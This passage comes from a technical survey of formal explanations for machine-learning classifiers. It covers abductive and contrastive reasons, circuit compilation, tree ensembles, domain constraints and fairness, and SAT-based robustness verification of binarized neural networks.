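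Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their results with those of Shih and colleagues, who had explained a Bayesian network classifier on the same congressional data. For one member's 16 votes, the smallest explanations for that classifier contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks and got explanations of three to five votes for the same member. They suggest that the networks may generalise better. But the length of a smallest explanation depends only on the function a classifier computes, so comparing different classifiers doesn't show which method of computing explanations is better.

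### Compiling the classifier first

Shih and colleagues took the second approach and compiled their classifier into an *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD). This is like a decision tree, except that it tests the features in the same order on every path and stores identical parts only once. A decision tree for the parity of 100 features needs 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, while an OBDD needs only 199 test nodes, because each feature after the first needs just two nodes, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count.

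Darwiche and Hirth work with a more general form, the *Decision-DNNF circuit*. It consists of and-gates whose inputs share no variables, and or-gates of the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), which test X and continue with the subcircuit μ or ν. Every OBDD converts directly into such a circuit. If the college tests E, F, G and W in that order, its circuit is

- root = (E ∧ A) ∨ (¬E ∧ false)
- A = (¬F ∧ true) ∨ (F ∧ B)
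- B = (G ∧ true) ∨ (¬G ∧ W)

Two operations turn this into the complete reason for a decision. The first, *consensus*, adds μ ∧ ν as a third input to every or-gate. This leaves the function unchanged, because if μ and ν both hold, the gate is already true whatever the value of X. The second, *filtering*, replaces every literal that is false for the instance with the constant *false*.

For Greg, filtering removes the literals ¬E, F, G and ¬W. Consensus has already added W to gate B, so B reduces to W. It has also added B to gate A, so A becomes ¬F ∨ W. The root becomes E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), which is Greg's complete reason. Without consensus, filtering removes the branch F ∧ B, because Greg is not a first-time applicant, and leaves E ∧ ¬F. This explanation omits his work experience only because the circuit happens to test F first.

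Both operations take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many abductive explanations the decision has. In the resulting *reason circuit*, each variable appears either only plain or only negated, which makes many questions easy to answer. To test for bias, for example, we replace all unprotected literals with "true" and check whether the result is always true. If only F is protected, Greg's reason becomes true ∧ (¬F ∨ true), which is always true, so the decision is unbiased. If F and W are both protected, it becomes ¬F ∨ W, which can be false, so the decision is biased. A program can also find the characteristics that appear in every explanation, or check a "because" statement, without listing the explanations, which may be exponentially many.

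Compilation is now the computationally hard step. "Linear time" here means linear in the size of the circuit, which may be exponentially larger than the classifier it came from. Compilation makes sense for answering many questions about one classifier that compiles well, while a solver is the better choice for a few questions or for a model too complex to compile.

### Forests and boosted trees

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees and are among the most accurate models for tabular data. In a random forest, the trees vote on the class. In boosted trees, each tree adds a score to one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

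*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six small trees that classify irises into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. One flower has a petal length of 1.4 cm and is labelled "setosa". With petal length fixed at that value, the scores of the two setosa trees add up to 0.723 whatever the other measurements are. The two versicolor trees can reach at most 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641, and the virginica total stays at −0.416. Setosa therefore always has the highest total, so petal length alone is an abductive explanation, and it is the only one.

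The test in this example maximises the lead that a rival class can reach while the fixed features keep their values. Earlier work gave the solver linear constraints on the scores. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues say in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* that these constraints make the method scale badly, and they use MaxSAT solvers instead. These solvers look for a valuation that satisfies all hard constraints and maximises the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The hard constraints make each tree end in a leaf that fits the fixed features, and the weights represent the scores.

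Izza and colleagues extend the approach to random forests with weighted votes and give a single propositional encoding for weighted-vote forests, majority-vote forests and boosted trees. The encoding can also be used to find smallest explanations. In their experiments on realistic models, the propositional methods were often faster than SMT-based ones. In a 2022 survey, Marques-Silva makes the stronger claim that, for random forests, exact explanations have proved quicker to compute than heuristic ones.

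*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) compiles random forests into circuits. Forests are hard to encode in CNF because expressing a majority vote requires either exponential size or extra variables, such as one for each tree's vote. A SAT solver can handle the extra variables, but the encoding is then no longer a formula over the features alone, so one can't compute a complete reason from it directly.

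Their solution uses a *sorting network*, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each put two values in order. If true counts as larger than false, the larger of two truth values is their disjunction and the smaller is their conjunction, so each comparator consists of an or-gate and an and-gate. Given the formulas for "tree 1 votes yes" through "tree 8 votes yes", the network puts the true values first, so its fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote yes. With more than two classes, the method compares them in pairs.

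For a forest of 100 trees on a dataset with five classes, Ji and Darwiche built circuits with 83,106 nodes in 7 seconds, while an earlier method that produces decision diagrams took 55 minutes and 1.1 million nodes. But these circuits don't yet allow complete reasons to be computed in linear time. For that, Ji and Darwiche combine the trees into decision graphs that never repeat a test needlessly, a step for which they have no useful bound on the running time. They accept that solver methods handle the largest number of trees. Compilation takes more computation, but it gives all the explanations of a decision and all the shortest ways to flip it.

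The minimum number of changes needed to flip a decision can be calculated from the complete reason. Each literal counts as 1, an "or" adds the numbers of its parts, and an "and" takes the smallest. This requires that the parts of each "or" share no variables. For Greg's E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), ¬F ∨ W gives 2 and E gives 1, so one change is enough.

A third option is to change the model. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) encode rule ensembles for a SAT solver and report a significant advantage over the MaxSAT method for tree ensembles, on both tabular and image data. This is a reason to consider rule ensembles where they are accurate enough, but it doesn't make an existing forest faster to explain, because the models differ. Hu and colleagues also identify poor scalability as the main weakness of formal explanations.

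### Easy and hard classifiers

Some classifiers don't require a solver. For a decision tree, we can test whether a set of features is sufficient by checking it against each path that leads to the other class. The set is sufficient if it contains a contradiction to every such path. The college's tree has two, ¬E and E ∧ F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W. Greg's value for E contradicts the first, and his values for F and W each contradict the second, so {E, W} is sufficient. Deletion with this test takes *polynomial* time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. We can also find a smallest contrastive explanation quickly, by picking the path with the fewest contradictions. But a smallest abductive explanation is a smallest hitting set for the contradictions, and finding one is NP-hard even for trees.

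In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the outcome. The college's classifier is monotonic if we replace F with "has applied before". To test {E, W} for Greg, we give him the worst values for everything else and run the classifier once. If he still gets in, {E, W} is sufficient. Finding a smallest explanation is still hard, because for a CNF without negations and an instance in which every feature is true, a smallest abductive explanation is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every clause.

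Reasons are even easier to compute for naive Bayes classifiers. Each feature multiplies the odds by its own factor, so we can work out separately how far changing each one could shift the odds toward the other class. A smallest abductive explanation keeps the features that could shift the odds most and frees as many of the others as possible without letting the odds cross the cut-off.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* proves that finding even one explanation for a decision is NP-hard for random forests, boosted ensembles and networks of threshold units. The proof starts from any CNF formula α and adds a variable that does not occur in it. It then defines a classifier that accepts the valuations satisfying α, except for the one in which every variable is true. The task is to explain why the classifier rejects that one. If α is unsatisfiable, the classifier rejects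 everything, and the only explanation is the empty set. If α is satisfiable, the classifier accepts a satisfying valuation with the added variable false, so the explanation cannot be empty. Finding one explanation therefore decides whether α is satisfiable. Any CNF formula can be rewritten in polynomial time as each of the three kinds of classifier, so explaining them is NP-hard too.

| Classifier | One abductive explanation | Smallest abductive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
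|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (two classes) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision tree | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Random forest | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

People often say that decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not, without defining "interpretable". In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues used computational complexity to compare models, counting one kind as more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. The results for trees and networks in the last two columns of the table are theirs.

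*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* extends the comparison to nine questions. Three are about explaining single decisions. The other six are about a whole class, for example how many inputs belong to it or whether a given feature is irrelevant to it. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but none is tractable for random forests, boosted trees, Boolean neural networks, decision lists (ordered if-then rules) or DNF formulas.

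But the ranking depends on which questions are asked. The questions so far were mostly *local*, about one instance. A *global* sufficient set is a set of features that determines the decision for every instance. For the college, it consists of all four features, since each affects the decision for someone. In general, Bassan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the smallest such set is the set of all features that are not redundant.

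Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare the local and global questions when the guarantee only has to hold with a certain probability. In the local version, adding a feature can lower that probability, so monotonicity fails and the deletion algorithm breaks. If all 16 applicants are equally likely, a random one gets in with probability 7/16, but only 6/16 among those with Greg's poor grades. The global version averages over all instances, measuring how often two random applicants who agree on the chosen features get the same decision. This is 50.8% for the empty set and 51.6% for {G}. Adding a feature never lowers this number, because when a group is divided, the parts are on average at least as uniform as the whole.

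Deletion therefore works again. Bassan and colleagues prove that, when a dataset stands in for the distribution of inputs, deletion finds a minimal global set in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks. The local version remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, and even for decision trees when the features are independent. The global set is easier to compute partly because its guarantee is weaker, holding on average over a dataset instead of for every input. Finding a minimal global set is thus as tractable for a neural network as for a decision tree, but few people would conclude that the two are equally interpretable.

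A more basic objection is that tractability doesn't measure how easily a person can understand a model. A decision tree for the parity of 20 features has more than a million leaves. All nine questions can be answered in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but nobody could learn anything by reading it. Conversely, the college's rule in DNF has three short terms that anyone can understand, although none of the nine questions is tractable for DNF formulas in general. Complexity classes describe how computing time grows across a family of models, while a reader is usually looking at one model of a particular size.

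If no program can reliably answer a question about large forests, an unaided person can't either. Intractability may therefore still count against a claim that large models of some kind are interpretable, but tractability does little to support one.

Even for computers, the complexity classes are only a rough guide, since SAT solvers can often solve problems that are intractable in theory. Random forests and neural networks have the same entries in every column of the table, but they differ in practice. MaxSAT solvers can now compute explanations for fairly complex ensembles, while Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement in computing plain abductive explanations for neural networks since those first experiments with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

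## Over which inputs must a reason hold?

An abductive explanation must guarantee the decision for every combination of values of the features it leaves out, including combinations that may never occur. Suppose that everyone with work experience has applied to the college before, written W → ¬F. A formula like this, which specifies the valuations that can occur, is called a *domain constraint*. This one excludes the four valuations in which F and W are both true, leaving twelve possible applicants, of whom the college admits five. Under the standard definition, a reason must still hold over all 16 valuations. Leaving out the four impossible ones can shorten a reason and can change whether a decision counts as biased.

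### Classifier models

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, make the choice of inputs part of the definition of a classifier. Their *classifier model* is a pair (S, f), where S is a set of some or all of the valuations and f assigns a class to each valuation in S. For the college, S could contain all 16 valuations or only the 12 possible ones.

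Their language has a symbol for each feature, a symbol t(c) meaning "the class is c", and an operator [X] for every finite set X of features. Whether a formula is true depends on the input s at which we evaluate it:

- A feature p is true at s if s makes p true.
- t(c) is true at s if f(s) = c.
- ¬φ is true at s if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at s if both φ and ψ are.
- [X]φ is true at s if φ is true at every input in S that agrees with s on all the features in X.

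[X]φ means "with the features in X unchanged, φ necessarily holds". Its counterpart ⟨X⟩φ, short for ¬[X]¬φ, means that φ holds for at least one input in S that agrees with s on X. If X is empty, [∅]φ means that φ holds for every input in S. Logics with such operators for necessity and possibility are called modal logics.

In Liu and Lorini's example, Alice applies for a loan. She is not male, has a job, and rents a flat in the city centre. The bank accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or own their home, so it rejects her. The formula [{male, owner}]t(reject) is true at Alice's input because the bank rejects everyone who is neither male nor a homeowner. Both features are needed, since ⟨{male}⟩t(accept) and ⟨{owner}⟩t(accept) are also true. Together, these three formulas mean that {male, owner} is an abductive explanation. The formula ⟨{employed, owner, centre}⟩t(accept)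 means that a change of gender alone could get her the loan. If gender is a protected feature, it also means that the decision is biased.

A propositional formula is true or false of one input at a time, so "E ∧ W guarantees admission" is a statement about formulas, made from outside the logic. In the modal language, this statement is a formula that can be negated or combined with others. For a fixed classifier with finitely many features, long propositional formulas could express the same things, so the advantage of the modal language is convenience.

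The language can express counterfactuals. Liu and Lorini follow the philosopher David Lewis and count "if φ were true, ψ would be true" as correct when ψ holds at every input in S that makes φ true and otherwise differs from the actual input in as few features as possible. For example, if Alice were male or owned her home, the bank would accept her.

They state that for a single feature, such a counterfactual and a contrastive explanation are equivalent. This is true if S contains every valuation, but it can fail under a constraint. For example, the first-time applicant passed the exam but was rejected for having neither good grades nor work experience. Under W → ¬F, the most similar applicant with work experience has also applied before, and the college admits that applicant. So "with work experience, this applicant would get in" is true, but {W} is not a contrastive explanation, because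 no possible applicant differs from this one in W alone.

An extension of the framework covers missing information. For example, an applicant who owns a flat forgets to say whether she has a job. The bank's system can't determine the right decision, but it can determine that she should be accepted if she is employed. *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) deals with uncertainty about the classifier itself. It replaces f with a set of candidate functions and uses one operator for "whatever the input" and another for "whichever the classifier". A propositional formula can't describe such partial knowledge, because each formula defines exactly one function. Suppose an auditor knows only that a college's rule is either E or E ∧ ¬F. The auditor can be sure that {E, F} is sufficient for Greg's admission, but no set is a minimal reason under both rules.

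Liu and Lorini (2021) also work out how hard it is to decide whether some classifier model and input make a given formula true:

| Language | Fixed, finite set of features | No limit on the features |
|---|---|---|
| [∅] is the only operator | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| All operators [X] | Polynomial | NEXPTIME-complete |

NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones and are known to have no polynomial-time solution. Any [X] can be rewritten using only [∅], but the rewritten formula lists every combination of values for the features in X, so its length grows exponentially with the number of those features. The polynomial results are less encouraging than they look because they treat the number of features as a constant, so they don't show how fast the running time grows with it. Liu and Lorini plan to translate their formulas into propositional logic and use SAT solvers on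 them.

### Leaving out the impossible

In Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, a classifier with a constraint is a partial function, undefined on impossible inputs. A term then guarantees a decision if every possible input that fits the term gets that decision. To find these reasons, one computes the prime implicants of "constraint → classifier" with existing programs. For the college that formula is

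(W → ¬F) → (E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W))

Joining the constraint and the classifier with "and", the mistake that Choi and colleagues avoided in their encoding, produces the longest reasons.

Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason computed without the constraint contains one computed with it, possibly the same one. Using the constraint therefore never makes the shortest reason longer. Over all 16 valuations, the rejected first-time applicant has the reason F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W. The constraint W → ¬F rules out first-time applicants with work experience, so F ∧ ¬G is enough.

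The shorter reason is guaranteed to hold only if the constraint does. Someone with work experience may one day apply for the first time, having passed the exam with poor grades. The college would admit this person, although F ∧ ¬G was supposed to guarantee a rejection. The longer reason F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W would still hold. Anyone worried about data-entry errors, deliberate manipulation or a changing population therefore has good grounds for insisting that a reason hold for all inputs.

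For contrastive explanations, however, considering all inputs is less safe, because the only input that changes the decision may be impossible. Over all 16 valuations, {W} is a contrastive explanation for the rejected applicant, but changing W produces a first-time applicant with work experience, which is an impossible combination.

### Reasons that add nothing

Greg's reasons {E, F} and {E, W} are both still sufficient and minimal under the constraint, but {E, F} now covers every case that {E, W} covers, and more. Four possible applicants share Greg's values for E and F. Only two share his values for E and W, and both are among the four, because everyone with work experience has applied before.

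Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, call such reasons redundant or superfluous and show that there can be exponentially many of them. For example, suppose a classifier copies one feature, and that feature is true exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features are true. If all 21 are true, the copied feature is a reason for the decision, but so is each of the 184,756 sets of 10 features chosen from the other 20, even though the classifier uses none of those 20.

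To fix this, they compare the *coverage* of reasons, meaning the set of possible inputs that fit each one, and discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. In the copying example, only the copied feature remains, and Greg is left with {E, F}. If several reasons cover exactly the same inputs, one can keep a single representative.

This makes the computation harder, because confirming that a reason survives requires showing that every reason with larger coverage fails, and each failure needs its own counterexample. The problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it on the same level of the polynomial hierarchy as finding a smallest abductive explanation for a neural network.

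Gorji and Rubin considered a similar rule but rejected it because it can discard the shorter reason. In one of their classifiers, a decision tree trained on 6,945 patients with head injuries, one patient's path has five conditions. Without the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one age group, one motor-response category and so on, the reason has four conditions, two of which exclude other age groups. Adding the constraint allows a second reason with only three conditions, which replaces those two with the patient's own age group. The four-condition reason covers more patients, so a coverage test would discard the shorter one. Gorji and Rubin return both because the choice depends on whether one prefers brevity or generality, which can't be decided by logic alone.

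The other case study, on finished games of noughts and crosses, shows why somebody might want the coverage test anyway. Player X has won with the top row. Once the constraint includes the rules of play, the decision has 46 non-equivalent reasons. One of them is that three particular squares are blank and a fourth contains an O. This guarantees that X won, because O hasn't had enough turns to win and the board isn't full enough for a draw, but it doesn't mention any square that contains an X.

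The choice of inputs also affects fairness. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could alter it, but a constraint can make such a change impossible. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine an employer who refuses a bonus to all women in a country where only women may take three months of parental leave. No possible employee differs only in gender from a woman who has taken this leave, so the refusal doesn't count as biased if only possible employees are considered. Cooper and Bousdira therefore call a decision unfair if every reason that survives the coverage test contains a protected feature. The refusal is unfair by this definition because its only surviving reason is her gender.

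Their definition can reverse the verdict on Greg. If F is protected, his admission looks fair over all 16 valuations, because {E, W} doesn't mention F. Under W → ¬F, {E, W} no longer counts as a reason, and the decision is unfair. Although the college's formula gives credit for work experience in its own right, that credit never makes a difference among the applicants who can exist, because everyone who has it has applied before.

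Ignoring a constraint can also make a fair decision look unfair. Suppose a free course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. If we ignore the fact that only employed people can be on maternity leave, accepting somebody appears to require both conditions, so the decision seems to depend on a protected feature. Once we include that constraint, "not employed" is a sufficient reason, and the decision is fair. Cooper and Bousdira prove that ignoring constraints can hide an unfair decision only if some constraint links a protected feature to an unprotected one, but that false alarms can happen without such a link.

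### Constraints learned from data

Someone has to supply the constraints, but nobody may know them all for a dataset with dozens of features. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract them from the training data in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They delete the class column, treat each feature in turn as the target, and use a MaxSAT solver to list minimal if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data. One rule from an income dataset is "if the relationship is husband, then the marital status is married".

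They tested the method on 62 versions of 24 datasets, with three kinds of classifier. The rules often made abductive explanations much shorter. On the income data, the smallest explanation fell from an average of 7.5 features to 3.7 for a decision list, and from 7.5 to 3.0 for a binarized neural network. Sometimes the reduction was slight, such as from 2.0 to 1.8 for boosted trees on a lending dataset. Contrastive explanations became longer, because the rules exclude some of the easiest ways to change a decision. For boosted trees on the income data, the smallest ones grew from an average of 1.1 features to 2.1.

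Yu and colleagues also used the rules to reassess three popular heuristic explainers. LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight for its contribution to a decision, and Anchor returns a set of conditions that usually lead to it. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues took the features whose weights favoured the decision. They counted an explanation as correct if its features really were sufficient, first over all inputs and then only over inputs that obey the rules. These are the average shares of correct explanations:

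| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

So a large part of the apparent error came from counterexamples that the rules exclude. Testing heuristic explanations against all inputs may count errors on cases that never arise. Still, none of the three methods reached 100% on average, and most of their correct explanations contained redundant features. A long list of features is more likely to be sufficient, which may inflate SHAP's score in particular.

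These figures depend on the rules being true. On held-out data, individual rules were right just over 99% of the time, but the method found about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each rule fails for 1% of new instances, a new instance breaks 20 rules on average. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual instances, and these may well include the people for whom an explanation matters most.

Yu and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. After computing an explanation, their program removes the rules one at a time and checks whether the guarantee still holds. This leaves a minimal set of rules that the explanation depends on, so a reader who doubts one of them knows not to rely on the explanation.

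### Reasons that hold for most inputs

Even over possible inputs, a single rare exception can force a long explanation. Besides excluding inputs that can't occur, or, as is common with neural networks, inputs far from the instance, one can allow a few exceptions. In the definition that Bassan and colleagues use, a set X of features is *δ-sufficient* for the decision on v if

Pr(κ(z) = κ(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X) ≥ δ,

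where z is a random input and δ is a threshold such as 0.85. Setting δ to 1 gives back the ordinary definition, as long as every input has some chance of occurring.

Suppose all 16 applicants are equally likely. Of the eight who passed the exam, the college admits seven, or 87.5%. That exceeds δ = 0.85, so {E} alone is a reason for Greg's admission, and it is shorter than either of his exact reasons.

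But the set stops being sufficient if we add his poor grades. The college admits only three (75%) of the four applicants who passed the exam and have poor grades. Monotonicity fails because the one exception is among those four.

This breaks the method of dropping one feature at a time. Suppose we try Greg's features in the order E, F, W, G:

1. Without E, the chance of admission is 50%. E stays.
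2. Without F, it is still 100%. F goes.
3. Without W, only E and G are left, and the chance falls to 75%. W stays.
4. Without G, it is 100% again. G goes.

The result, {E, W}, isn't minimal, because W is also unnecessary once G is removed. A second pass would fix this case, but in other cases we may need to drop several features together because dropping any one of them alone fails.

The relaxation to δ-sufficient sets is meant to make explanations simpler to read, but it makes them harder to compute. Finding a minimal δ-sufficient set is hard even for decision trees, though *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives polynomial methods for restricted kinds of trees, including monotone trees. Bassan and colleagues add that for a single decision, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a bounded factor of the smallest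 size.

The relaxed reason no longer guarantees the decision for a particular person. The one applicant who passed the exam and was rejected also fits {E}. Reasons for opposite decisions can apply to the same person. With δ = 0.75, {E} is a reason for admitting Greg, and "first application and poor grades" is a reason for rejecting the other applicant. Anyone who has passed the exam and is applying for the first time with poor grades fits both reasons.

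The percentages also depend on the assumed distribution. If half of those who pass the exam are first-time applicants with neither good grades nor experience, {E} leads to admission only half the time. Using probabilistic reasons therefore requires a good estimate of how common each kind of input is, while using a domain constraint requires knowing only which kinds exist.

### Reasons taken from a sample

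Another option is to require a reason to hold only for the inputs in some dataset. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this is equivalent to adding an artificial constraint that no other inputs are possible. Reasons are then easy to compute for any classifier, including one that can be run but not inspected. With m instances and n features, testing whether a set is sufficient takes time proportional to mn, and deletion finds a minimal sufficient set in time proportional to mn².

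The guarantee then doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset. A sample might contain 15 of the college's 16 kinds of applicant, missing only the one who passed the exam and was rejected. In this sample everyone who passed got in, so {E} is Greg's only minimal reason. If that applicant is added, {E} is no longer a reason, and {E, F} and {E, W} become his minimal reasons. More data can therefore both remove minimal reasons and create new ones.

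Sample-based reasons can also contradict each other. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a classifier labels a mouse as a mammal because it gives milk to its young, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons may hold throughout a sample that contains no platypus, but a platypus fits both. Exact reasons over the whole feature space can't conflict like this, because an input that fitted two conflicting reasons would have to receive two classes.

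Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, investigate whether a better choice of reasons could avoid the problem. They write down properties that one would like an explanation method to have and prove which of them are compatible. No method that explains an instance by its own feature values can always do all of the following:

- return at least one explanation for every decision
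- include no feature that is unnecessary within the sample
- avoid explanations of different decisions that could fit the same input

The result applies to every such method, however it chooses among the sufficient sets. Earlier methods either did not guarantee that an explanation exists or allowed explanations to conflict. Amgoud and colleagues guarantee both existence and consistency, but their explanations may not be minimal within the sample. One of their methods explains a simpler substitute model, whose explanations can be found in polynomial time. Its explanations are consistent because they all come from one function on the whole feature space, but outside the sample that function may disagree with the classifier.

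## How can logic check a property of the whole classifier?

An explanation covers one decision, but a bank or a regulator may want to know whether a property holds for every decision. Darwiche gives the example of a loan applicant who differs from an approved applicant only in having a higher income. The bank may want a guarantee that the classifier will approve this person too. Testing the classifier on past applications might reveal a violation, but finding none would not prove that there are none among other possible applications.

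To prove such a property, we use "and" to join the classifier's formula to the negation of the property, then run a SAT solver on the result. If no valuation satisfies the combined formula, no input violates the property, so the property is proved. If the solver finds a satisfying valuation, it gives us a counterexample, which is a specific input (or pair of inputs) on which the property fails.

### Four properties written as searches

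Here κ(x) is the class that the classifier gives to an input x. Each property below holds exactly when the search beside it finds nothing.

| Property | What the solver searches for |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the decision on v | An input x that differs from v in at most k features, with κ(x) ≠ κ(v) |
| Equivalence of two classifiers | An input x with κ₁(x) ≠ κ₂(x) |
| Monotonicity in feature i | Inputs x and y that agree except that xᵢ is false and yᵢ is true, where κ(x) is yes and κ(y) is no |
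| Independence from a protected feature p | Inputs x and y that agree on every feature except p, with κ(x) ≠ κ(y) |

A robustness check might start with an applicant who failed the college's exam, is applying for the first time and has neither good grades nor work experience. With k = 1 the search fails, because passing the exam isn't enough on its own and no other change helps without it. With k = 2 the solver can return the same applicant with a passed exam and good grades. The smallest k for which the search succeeds is the size of the decision's smallest contrastive explanation.

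Suppose the college considers dropping work experience from its rule, which would leave E ∧ (¬F ∨ G). A solver checking whether the two rules are equivalent finds that the change affects only first-time applicants who passed the exam and have work experience but poor grades. Engineers can use the same check when they shrink a trained network to fit on a small device, to find out whether the smaller network's outputs ever differ from the original's.

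Checking the last two properties requires two copies of the classifier in one formula, one for x and one for y. The searches for two applicants who differ only in G or only in F were checks of this kind, and they showed that the college's rule is monotonic in good grades but not independent of F. Any domain constraint has to apply to both copies, or the solver may return a pair that includes an applicant who can't exist.

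We can require robustness for every input at once by replacing v with a second copy of the classifier, but no classifier that uses both classes meets this requirement, even with k = 1. We can turn any admitted applicant into any rejected one by changing one feature at a time, and the decision has to flip at some step. A workable global definition therefore has to make exceptions, for example for inputs that are borderline for the classifier.

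### From a binarized network to clauses

All this assumes that we have the classifier's formula. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact encoding for binarized networks and uses it to check robustness. Each block in these networks takes inputs of −1 or 1, computes weighted sums, rescales each sum with constants learned in training, and outputs 1 for each result that is at least 0 and −1 for each that is not.

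Their example block has two inputs with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, so the sum is

y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

The rescaling step subtracts a mean of −0.1, divides by 2, multiplies by 0.12 and adds 0.1:

z = 0.12 · (y + 0.1) / 2 + 0.1

| x₁ | x₂ | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.196 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.076 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.044 | −1 |

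The output is −1 only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. If we read 1 as true and −1 as false, the whole block, including its decimals, computes the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

Nobody can write out such a table for a neuron with 200 inputs, so we derive the clause by algebra. The condition z ≥ 0 simplifies to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 (rounded). The left side is always an integer, so we can raise the bound to the integer −1 without changing the outcome for any input. We then replace each x by 2b − 1, where b is 1 for true and 0 for false, which gives b₁ − b₂ ≥ −0.5. Since −b₂ equals (¬b₂) − 1, the condition becomes b₁ + (¬b₂) ≥ 0.5, which means that at least one of the literals b₁ and ¬b₂ is true.

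The same steps turn every neuron into a statement of the form "the output is true exactly when at least D of these n literals are true". This is a *cardinality constraint*. As with a forest's majority vote, a compact CNF needs extra variables. Narodytska and colleagues use a counter, with a variable r(i, j) for "at least j of the first i literals are true", defined by

r(i, j) ↔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1, j−1))

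where lᵢ is the i-th literal. The last variable, r(n, D), is the neuron's output. The number of extra variables grows with n times D.

The final layer computes a score for each class, and comparing two scores is again a cardinality constraint. To check robustness on an image, we add constraints that keep every pixel within ε of its original value and require the predicted class to differ from the correct label.

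### The 2018 experiment

Narodytska and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on two harder versions, one with rotated digits and one with photographs in the background. Their network had four hidden blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the rest. It correctly classified 95.7% of ordinary MNIST test images, 71% of the rotated ones and 70% of those with backgrounds. They took 200 correctly classified images from each dataset, 20 for each digit, and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 grey levels. They limited the solver to five minutes per image. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

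On ordinary MNIST, the SAT solver settled 180 of the 200 images for ε = 1 and 191 for ε = 5, meaning that it either found a change that fooled the network or proved that there was none. These counts combine both outcomes, so they don't measure how robust the network was. An integer programming solver settled between 130 and 165 images on the same problem.

Narodytska and colleagues also tried a method that splits the network after its first block. The solver picks an output of that block and checks whether the rest of the network could turn it into a wrong answer. If not, the solver rules out that output and others that fail for the same reason. With ε = 1, this method settled 191 images with backgrounds and proved 138 of them robust. With ε = 5, it settled 116 and proved only 4 robust. Larger changes make the network easier to fool, but they also make robustness harder to prove where it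 holds.

No encoding will remove this difficulty in general. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that deciding whether a binarized network ever outputs a given class is NP-complete. The proof builds a network from any CNF formula. A clause such as x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ becomes a neuron that computes the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2, which is negative only if all three inputs are −1. A last neuron checks that every clause neuron outputs 1, so the network can output 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

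However, the difficulty of checking depends heavily on the property. Suppose a rectangular patch covers part of an image. If the pixels in the patch can take any values, checking robustness is NP-complete. If they must all have the same colour, it takes polynomial time. As the colour changes, each neuron in the first layer switches at most once, so a first layer of 200 neurons divides the possible colours into at most 201 ranges. The network's output is constant within each range, so it is enough to run the network once per range for every position of the patch.

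### Training networks that are easy to verify

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, made these checks at least hundreds of times faster by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver handles cardinality constraints directly instead of breaking them into clauses, which alone gave a speedup of more than a hundred times. For instance, if a neuron fires when at most b of its literals are true, and b + 1 are already true, the solver immediately sets the neuron to off.

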